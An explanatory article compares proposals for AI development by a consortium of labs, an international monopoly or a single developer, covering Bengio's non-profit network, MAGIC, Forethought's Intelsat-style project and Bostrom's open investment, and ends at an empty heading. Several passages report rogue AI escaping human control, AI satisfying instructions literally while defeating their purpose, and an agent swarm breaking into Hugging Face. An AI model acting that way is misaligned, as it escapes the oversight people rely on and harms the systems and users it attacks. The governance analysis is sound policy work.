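# Proposals for a consortium of leading AI labs instead of control by a single developer

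## What a consortium of AI labs is, and what it would replace

A consortium of AI labs is a group of separate organisations that develop advanced AI and bind themselves by agreement to share research, resources or decisions. Some researchers and company leaders argue that the most powerful AI should come from such a group rather than from a single company, state project or international facility. Their proposals differ in what the members would share. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of new non-profit labs in 2023. In 2026, leading AI companies proposed common standards and limits on the pace of development, which would leave each company in control of its own models.

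### Basic terms

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of the debate concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some writers use a stricter definition. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, reserves the term for AI that reaches human level in every cognitive area.

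Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on its data. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model, so theft is a constant worry. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators have used it as a rough proxy for capability. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. "Effective compute" also counts the gains from better algorithms.

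Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, compares the difficulty to writing a contract. Nobody can write down everything they expect of a contractor, and a very capable contractor can follow the instructions literally while defeating their purpose. No one yet knows how to build a highly capable AI system that is guaranteed not to do the same. The extreme case is rogue AI, a system that pursues harmful goals outside human control.

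Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, has a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* applies it to the whole process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Only the loose sense describes something already under way.

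### Who leads, and how much of the research AI does

No developer is alone at the frontier in late 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leader by 12 points. Within three weeks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place by 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,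 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of work such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

AI now does much of the routine research work inside the labs. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company concedes that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain, and that people still choose the goals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent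 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

AI agents do less well at more open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data and then failed to change course. The trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading, but the result fits what the labs themselves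 report, which is that AI greatly speeds up research that people direct but does not yet direct it well.

### Three forms of single-developer control

Single-developer control means that one company, government project or international facility alone has the most capable AI. Each of these could arise in a different way.

One company could come to control advanced AI without anyone deciding that it should. Its best model could speed up its research, so that the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further, while rivals with weaker models gain less from theirs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group calls a rough note, sees a serious danger that this could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the project in effect holds all power. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this with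 measures such as imposing outside oversight, requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute.

Rising training costs also tend to reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs.

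The quick changes at the top of the rankings suggest that no company has yet pulled far ahead, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the rankings cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the systems behind the acceleration METR measured were internal ones that Anthropic had not released. A lab could be well ahead for some time before a public test showed it.

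A government could instead centralise development deliberately. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a scenario in which the United States takes direct control of AGI development, and outlines a legal route. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. On a literal reading, the government could use it to claim so much computing power that no private lab could train a frontier model, without nationalising any company. Whether the Act allows this, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts, is contested. Centralised development has official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

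Forethought compared one Western project with several and found it very unclear which would be better overall. Merging the projects would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but it could either increase or reduce racing with China. The group tentatively guessed that centralisation would do net harm, because it concentrates power.

The remaining route is an international facility with a monopoly. Several states would found one laboratory and forbid the most advanced development everywhere else, as in the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). More governments would have a say in running it than in running a national project. Despite the name, this is still single-developer control, because only one organisation would train the most capable models.

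### What the members share

In a consortium, by contrast, several members can each develop advanced AI under a shared agreement, which may cover any of five things.

| What members share | What it can mean in practice | What each lab can still keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Warnings about incidents, dangerous capabilities or attempted thefts; methods of testing | Its research, its models and all its decisions |
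| Safety research | Alignment methods and defences against rogue AI, which labs may exchange in confidence | Its other research and its models |
| Computing power and money | A common stock of chips or funds, which a joint body allots | What it does with its share |
| Access to models | Permission for other members to use, test or copy a model | The choice of what to train |
| Decisions on training and release | Joint approval before a member trains or releases a much more capable model | Its staff, its property and its everyday management |

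A group of labs can share information and nothing else on this list. For example, if one lab finds that its new model can help with a cyberattack, it could warn the others, and each lab, including the first, would still decide alone whether to continue training. Labs can also share the things that are harder to give up without fully sharing the easier ones. They could submit their training plans to a joint vote while keeping most of their research secret from each other.

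The proposals combine these elements differently. Bengio would have the labs in the network exchange their research, including advances in capability, under an umbrella organisation that might pool computing resources and part of the funding. Forethought gives the example of several projects that each need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. This arrangement shares a decision without requiring the projects to pool chips or research. Labs can also share their models to different degrees. A lab that lets others use its model over the internet can later cut them off, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over.

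The word "consortium" alone therefore indicates very little about how power or risk would be spread. Forethought reached a similar view, that how well an arrangement is designed seems to matter more than whether it has one developer or several.

### Arrangements that resemble a consortium

A standards body writes rules for a whole industry, and firms adopt them individually, either by choice or because a regulator requires it. A consortium may also write standards, but its members are obligated to each other to follow them. The distinction is less clear when a common standard sets the point at which a lab must stop training, because labs that bind themselves to that rule have in effect made a joint decision in advance. The companies' 2026 proposals are near the boundary between the two.

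A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict output or raise prices for their own gain. A consortium of AI labs bears an uncomfortable resemblance to one, because its members might agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. That would also restrict what they produce. Supporters would distinguish a consortium from a cartel by the purpose of the agreement and who benefits. Competition law has its own tests for making the distinction.

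Several developers working separately are also not a consortium. That is roughly the present situation, and many people inside the labs dislike it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework on pacing. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". They describe something close to what others call a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety work because its rivals might. Government regulation could temper that race, but the competitors would still answer to the state rather than to one another.

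Forethought argues for several AI projects over one largely because independent rivals have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice, and because they compete to offer the public better access. A consortium would have these benefits only if its members stayed independent enough to keep doing both.

"Decentralised AI" is also a confusing term, because two unrelated groups use it. In comments to the US National AI Advisory Committee, Bengio called the proposed labs a "decentralized, coordinated and multilateral network". *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) uses the term for AI development that relies on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries are hard to alter. Holders of digital tokens would vote on which projects to fund and who may use the results, and the ledger would permanently record changes to a model. Clifton and colleagues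 warn that one person can control a vote by secretly using many accounts, and that any voter can leak a dangerous discovery that voters are asked to decide on.

Under Bengio's plan, by contrast, a limited number of known labs would keep their defensive methods confidential, because publishing them would show attackers what to get around. Open-weight release is even further from a consortium, because once a developer has published a model's weights, a group can no longer decide who may have them.

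### Two borderline cases

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers exchange safety information, is a consortium only in the weakest sense, and only to the extent that its members are obliged to share. One of its technical reports sets out ways to assess dangerous capabilities. In one test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. The report also describes developers specifying in advance, in their own safety frameworks, which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk. Members therefore share methods, but each company makes its own judgment about the results. Such a forum would do little to prevent control by a single developer, because a member that pulled far ahead would owe the others information at most.

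A jointly owned facility is a borderline case of a consortium. If five labs closed their own frontier programmes and founded one laboratory together, they would share everything in the table, but there would be only one management and one set of weights to steal. Bengio wants the labs in the network to be independent because placing them all under one strong authority could create a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system.

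Some designs fall in between. Forethought imagines a central project that may only do the main training and safety tests, and must give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. The public would have a choice of suppliers, but all of them would depend on the same laboratory. A practical way to classify such cases is by whether a member could carry on with a comparable model of its own if the central body failed or abused its position. Labs that pool their chips but train separately could do so, while co-owners of a laboratory that holds the only copy of the weights could not.

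## Designs proposed by researchers

Several researchers who have designed alternatives to control by one company or one state would give the most advanced work to a single new project with many owners. The main exception is Bengio's September 2023 plan, which would keep several labs at the frontier and bind them to common rules. It is the most developed plan for a network of labs, although Bengio left some of its most important rules unwritten.

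### Bengio's network of non-profit labs

Bengio calls the network a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. He supports regulation but does not expect it to work perfectly, because some countries will have weak rules, some developers will ignore them or skimp on safety, and regulators still lack good methods for assessing catastrophic risks. If a rogue AI appeared despite regulation, people would need defences against it. Bengio imagines a cyberattack by millions of computer viruses, coordinated in ways that no human team could manage, or a mass of social-media accounts that each study one person before trying to change that person's mind. He thinks the defenders would need AI that is also more capable than people, which the labs would build.

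The plan is more ambitious than a programme of safety research. The designers of a rogue AI would probably start from the best published methods, so a defensive AI would have to outdo whatever those methods can produce. The labs would therefore need to make advances in capability and keep them secret. Their own systems could also turn against them, which is the risk the labs exist to counter. Bengio wants the labs to be careful and asks for urgent research on how to prevent this.

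The *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), addressed to the US National AI Advisory Committee, calls for two separate programmes. Universities would get more money for open research on AI safety and governance, while the network would do classified research on countermeasures.

The labs would be in many democratic countries. Bengio suggested starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He gave several reasons for including many countries. Computer viruses cross borders, so many governments would have to put the defences in place. A wider group could also hire talented people outside the United States and try more approaches. Finally, it would dilute power and leave several labs able to respond if one country's democracy collapsed or one lab produced a rogue AI.

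Each lab would be an independent non-profit organisation funded mostly by governments. It would work much as a university lab does, following its own ideas and building on what the others find. Bengio calls this mixture of mild rivalry and collaboration "coopetition", and points out that a few labs made most of the early advances behind today's AI. Unlike university labs, members would share their results only with each other and would have enough money for frontier-scale computing and staff.

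The labs' only mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, because Bengio expects any attempt at dominance to start an arms race. If they made a safe and useful discovery, for example in medicine, they would pass it to universities and companies to develop.

Besides any pooling of computing power and funds, the umbrella organisation would set the labs' governance rules and update their safety standards. It would also work with a separate, globally representative body that sets safety standards for every country, including undemocratic ones. Bengio wants a link to an institution such as the United Nations so that power does not become concentrated in a few rich countries at the expense of the Global South. The labs would also work closely with member countries' security agencies, which know the threats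 and would deploy many of the defences.

In a short summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio wrote that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power, and on strong governance with an international and democratic mandate. The governance is the least developed part of the plan. Bengio did not say how many labs there should be, how the umbrella organisation would vote, or whether it could stop a member's training run. He set no penalty for a lab that broke the ban on seeking dominance.

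These omissions are more serious because the network would be secret. Outside scientists and journalists could not see what the labs were building, so keeping the network honest would depend mainly on its own rules. The ban on military dominance would also be hard to apply. A system that can defeat an expert cyberattack could probably also carry one out, and the labs would be developing it alongside security agencies interested in both defense and attack.

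### Why Bengio excludes companies and direct state control

Bengio concedes that a company could probably raise money faster than a non-profit, and from more sources. But he objects that its investors would expect revenue to rise and push for a larger share of the market, which he sees as pursuing economic dominance. A company under that pressure has good reason to hide its discoveries from other labs. Hiding them would slow the work on defences and could leave one lab far ahead of the rest.

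Commercial pressure can also change what a lab builds. Bengio's example is an AI that cannot act autonomously, which would be safer but have fewer commercial uses. Labs already face this choice. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that can act on their own, broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach.

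Governments could be tempted to use the labs' work to gain a military advantage, beat other countries economically or suppress political opponents at home. Bengio wants governments to fund the labs without directing them. To make this possible, democratic governments would negotiate the funding together and agree from the start to rule out such aims.

In *Charting a New Course*, written after the 2023 conflict on OpenAI's board, Leader (2023) argued instead that elected governments should develop AGI themselves, because private organisations had proved secretive and prone to conflicts of interest. The United States would set up a national development agency, perhaps funded by a tax on technology companies, and join a coalition of democracies that share research.

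The disagreement is largely about who would hold the developers to account. Voters can remove a government but have no direct control over an independent lab. In Bengio's plan, the labs would answer jointly to several democracies, which protects their independence only if no single government is indispensable. If one country supplied most of the money or chips, it could impose its wishes by threatening to withdraw them, whatever the charter said. Bengio proposed no limit on the share one country could supply.

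### How Bengio's position had developed by December 2025

Bengio continued to worry about both rogue AI and concentrated power. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (October 2024), he asked who would control machines smarter than people, and whether anyone could. His practical proposals changed more than his concerns. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that is trustworthy by design. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, he describes LawZero's project, "Scientist AI", as both a guardrail and a way of building safe systems. He also calls for international treaties on AI safety, with hardware and software to verify that countries comply.

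Bengio's idea of the coalition also seems to have changed. The 2023 Five Eyes suggestion included the United States, where most frontier labs are based. In October 2025, according to The Logic (2025), he urged Canada to join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI, or be dominated by the United States, China and their technology giants. The coalition had become, at least partly, a counterweight to the United States.

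By December 2025, Bengio was describing the problem more broadly. His paper *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) names three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. He argues that countries should manage the most advanced AI as a global public good because its risks are also global. In a talk earlier that year, he said that AGI should not be left solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

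The 2023 network was mainly meant to address rogue AI. The broader list of risks makes it harder to design, because measures against one risk can worsen another. Giving many people access to powerful AI makes it less likely that a few will dominate, but it also gives weak actors the means to cause chaos. A small group of labs under common rules is one possible compromise between these two risks.

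One lab, LawZero, now roughly fits Bengio's description. It is a non-profit, and in September 2026 the governments of two democracies, Canada and Germany, awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times. However, it has no sister labs or umbrella organisation, and its budget is modest for frontier work. In 2024 the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield put the cost of a single frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued.

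*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a newer proposal from Oxford, argues that mid-sized economies could produce frontier models within a few years without the United States by pooling the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain. Keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. The proposal also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but this overstates the available talent because it counts people who have left and may not want to return.

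In 2026, Bengio mostly appealed to governments to act. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that September, he said the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

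### The alternatives

The other designs range from a world monopoly to something close to the present market. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a monopoly held by a single international facility. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two institutions that would work alongside existing developers. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and spread access to it, while an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to study how to make AI safe. The paper has 11 co-authors, including Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

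The next two designs would be led by the United States. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment.

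Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The model has two versions, OGI-1 with one company and OGI-N with several.

| Design | How many developers | Who owns them | Who can veto a training run | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Several labs, number unspecified | Independent non-profits, mostly with public money | Unspecified; an umbrella body sets the rules | They get global safety standards and some of the network's safety methods |
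| MAGIC | One | Member states jointly | Member states ban large runs elsewhere; voting inside MAGIC is unspecified | They may join; those that refuse face chip controls |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Existing developers, and perhaps the Collaborative | A public-private partnership | No new veto | They may receive access; it may exclude dangerous states |
| AI Safety Project | Existing developers | Governments, labs and civil society could all take part | No new veto | They can use its published safety findings |
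| Belfield's partnership | Eventually perhaps one | The United States, allies and companies | The US government | Adversaries stay outside and cannot buy the best chips |
| Forethought's project | One project, with one or more contractors | Member states and investors; the US holds 52% | Mainly the US, though other founders hold kill switches | Those that stop frontier training share the benefits; others lose AI trade |
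| OGI-1 | One company | Shareholders worldwide | The company or its host government | They may buy shares or run rival projects |
| OGI-N | Several companies | Shareholders worldwide | Each company or its host government | They may buy shares or run rival projects |

### Many owners or many labs

The word "consortium" can refer to opposite arrangements. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be a monopoly with many joint owners, whereas Bengio's network would consist of separate labs that follow the same rules.

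Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think inspecting a model after training is too late. The model might gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to monitor the process constantly and be ready to stop it. They think this is more feasible at one site than at many. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would move on to slightly more capable models only if it succeeded. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

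The facility would have no internet connection. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that so much centralisation might slow safety research, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Citing Bengio, they therefore allow for a variant with fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. This variant would be much closer to Bengio's network, but it would keep MAGIC's ban on everyone else. Bengio's plan has no such ban, so companies and other countries could keep competing with the network.

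Belfield expects fewer developers mainly because of cost. If frontier training comes to need data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, only the largest companies and states will be able to afford it, and allies could share the cost. Belfield compares a private project, a national project and an allied one on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate. Belfield also acknowledges that an allied project would concentrate power further, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

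Forethought values a monopoly because a project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous point. To gain this lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop. The group tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas in its 2024 comparison of Western projects it leaned towards having several. The two views are compatible, since an international project would be subject to more governments than a purely American one. Forethought still counts abuse of power among the main drawbacks of such a project compared with well-regulated private companies.

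Bostrom leaves open whether one developer or several would be better. Competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers if AGI resembles earlier technologies. But if the main danger is losing control of it, the leading developer may need time to add safeguards, and close competitors would make it harder to take that time.

OGI-1 leaves control with a single developer whose shares are widely held, so it is not a consortium. OGI-N is close to the present market, and it is not a consortium either without some further agreement between the companies.

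Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control, but Bostrom argues that open investment would spread the gains from AGI more evenly than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake and foreigners had none.

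But Bostrom would also allow different classes of shares, carrying, for example, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. With those numbers, founders who held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held the lowest class. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread as well, but he sets no limit on how many the founders can hold.

The designs proposed by Ho and colleagues would leave the number of developers almost unchanged. Their proposed Collaborative might contract with existing labs for access to their models, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poorer countries, or it might develop models itself. Their proposed Safety Project resembles CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in its scale and shared resources. It could give several labs access to the same safety findings, but it would not prevent one of them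 from gaining a large lead.

### Who could stop a training run

MAGIC has the simplest rule for developers outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that governments closely monitor training runs above one compute threshold and forbid runs above a higher one. They proposed a limit of 10^24 operations for the moratorium. This was strict even in 2023, since Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 20 times that amount. Companies that rent out computing power would block larger runs, and member states would check each other's enforcement. The limit would fall as algorithms improved.

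MAGIC's internal rules are much vaguer. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how many votes each state would have, or whether one member could stop a training run that the others wanted. This is a large gap because the United States and China might both be founders, and members who disagree about whether a model is provably safe would need a way to settle the question.

In the allied partnership that Belfield describes, the US government would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, because voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The allies could object or leave, which would give real influence to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as they are home to essential parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield also thinks that an American leader would find it difficult to start a secret training run if several governments needed to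 know the schedule. However, the allies would have no veto, and leaving might achieve very little for an ally that had already handed over its money and chips.

Forethought proposed the most detailed voting system. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a contractor or deploying a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's example has nine founders, so six would have to consent. The eight founders besides the United States would together hold 15% of the equity, giving all nine 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without other shareholders.

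The United States could block a major decision alone, and under some conditions it might also come close to passing one alone. Companies can buy part of the 23% of equity on general sale, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and nobody else received those votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. To pass a major decision, it would then need only the consent of enough founders. Forethought's draft treaty omits the need for founders' consent, perhaps by oversight, and requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

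Under the draft treaty, members need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and must let inspectors verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The treaty's list of major decisions does not include approving such runs, so the United States could presumably grant or refuse approval alone.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the voting rules fail. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. Bostrom similarly suggests that data centres should run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal.

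Both safeguards are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. They could also stop a dangerous training run, but neither design has rules for when a country may use them this way. If any one founder could shut down the data centres at will, the project would have eight foreign vetoes that are not in its voting rules. Bostrom avoids this by requiring several countries to act together.

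In Bostrom's proposal, the host government holds the ordinary veto and could prevent a company from training or selling a dangerous model. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign shareholders. Using the veto could conflict with this promise, since a long halt on safety grounds might look to investors much like confiscation.

### What happens to outsiders

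The monopoly designs depend on cooperation from countries that might prefer to build AI themselves. MAGIC would be open to every state and would share its scientific and economic benefits among them. States that refused to join, or broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that broad membership conflicts with security, and suggest letting many countries join the moratorium while only a carefully selected group of scientists does the most advanced research.

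Under Forethought's proposal, non-members that stop training frontier models would receive cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would together hold 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. China could apply to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, partly to make China more likely to join.

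Belfield would keep adversaries out of the partnership because of the risk of espionage, and would keep restricting their access to the best chips. An adversary that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten force. To make negotiation more attractive, the partnership could show the adversary edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. This might reassure the adversary that no surprise attack was coming, but it would give it no share in decisions and little reason to trust the redactions.

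Under Bostrom's proposal, outsiders could buy shares in the companies, with a possible limit of 20% for any one country. He expects China would continue its own projects anyway, though perhaps less urgently if it also stood to profit from American success. The Intelsat precedent supports this caution, since the Soviet Union and its partners built a competing system called Intersputnik, and several other countries launched their own satellites.

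Bengio would deal with outsiders mainly through diplomacy. He wanted the United States to agree first with China on safety principles, including a commitment not to use powerful AI to attack or destabilise each other. Other countries would join later, and poorer ones would receive some of the benefits in return for passing safety laws and accepting international monitoring. The network would not depend on this agreement, since it is meant as insurance in case some country or group refuses to cooperate. This is a strength of the plan compared with MAGIC, but outsiders could race against the network.

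### How today's companies would come in

Belfield lists chips, skilled people, data and energy as resources these projects would need, and notes that a few large companies control almost all of them. Every design therefore has to give those companies an incentive to help, compel them to help or manage without them.

Companies would not be members of Bengio's proposed network of non-profit labs. They would face stricter regulation and might receive useful discoveries from the network. Bengio does not explain how new labs could overtake companies that already have far more money and computing power. This is the plan's most serious gap, because a defensive AI has to be more capable than the systems it may face. If the network fell behind, it would be preparing defences against outdated models. Companies could perhaps supply their models to the network under contract or spin off non-profit divisions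 that join it, but contracts would make the labs dependent on commercial firms, and spin-offs would require investors to give up valuable assets.

MAGIC would make the companies' most advanced training illegal, though they could continue to sell narrow systems, for example to read medical images or detect fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's resources and reputation to attract leading scientists. They do not discuss compensation for the companies or what would happen to models the companies had already trained. They also set aside whether any government could pass such a ban, though they suggest that the United States and a few others might start with national moratoria and turn these into a treaty.

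The two institutions described by Ho and colleagues would depend on the companies' goodwill. The Safety Project needs access to advanced models, but a researcher with access might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. Companies would be reluctant to risk their most valuable property. Ho and colleagues point out that some kinds of research need less access than others. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour by using a model over the internet. Studying its inner workings requires the weights, though an older model may be good enough.

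The Safety Project could also do harm by drawing safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can see how new models are made and argue for precautions. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts in both places. The Collaborative would have to spread powerful general-purpose AI widely enough to be useful without also spreading the means to misuse it, and Ho and colleagues are unsure whether it could.

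Belfield offers the most practical way to bring companies in. The partnership would begin with one pilot project and order a future generation of AI chips. If the pilot went well, it would buy the next generation too, and manufacturers would eventually sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it. Companies could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models for sale. Licensed organisations would get the older chips once the partnership had finished with them.

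Private frontier training would remain legal, but a company without the necessary chips could hardly do any. Belfield rejects outright nationalisation, partly because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. He expects the companies to cooperate only if they can profit. The partners would have to negotiate how to divide those profits and who may hold the model weights.

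Forethought's project would contract with one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contractors would gain access to much larger training runs, and the project would own the resulting models. Member states would forbid companies without a contract from training frontier models unless the project approved. These companies could buy shares in the project but would get no vote. Forethought does not say whether a sole contractor should take on the other companies' staff, or whether multiple contractors would share their research or compete.

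Bostrom doubts that companies would willingly exchange their own projects for contract work. He sees open investment as having an advantage here, because under OGI-N companies would keep their models, staff and management. The version with one company is much less favourable to the others. Governments could subsidise the chosen firm and restrict its competitors' access to chips, while the firm bought those competitors. The United States might have to grant an antitrust waiver, which is permission for a deal that competition law might otherwise forbid. Bostrom says the chosen company could be new or existing, but proposes no method for choosing it.

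## What the leading companies have proposed to do together

The leading AI companies made several proposals in 2026, all more modest than the researchers' designs. The companies mainly want common standards, outside inspection and a way to slow down at the same time as their competitors. Each company would still train and own its models.

### The employees' statement

In their July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were not asking for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be there in case one became necessary.

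The list of signers grew to 1,386. It includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The employees' statement does not bind their employers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger thezvi. OpenAI endorsed it cautiously, writing that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

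In their personal comments, the signers disagreed about how much to ask for and who should act first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond preparing the tools for one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. Schulman's approach could lead to a consortium, but Sutskever's conditions would be hard to meet without agreements between states. The one-sentence request is compatible with both positions, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

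### Amodei's September plan

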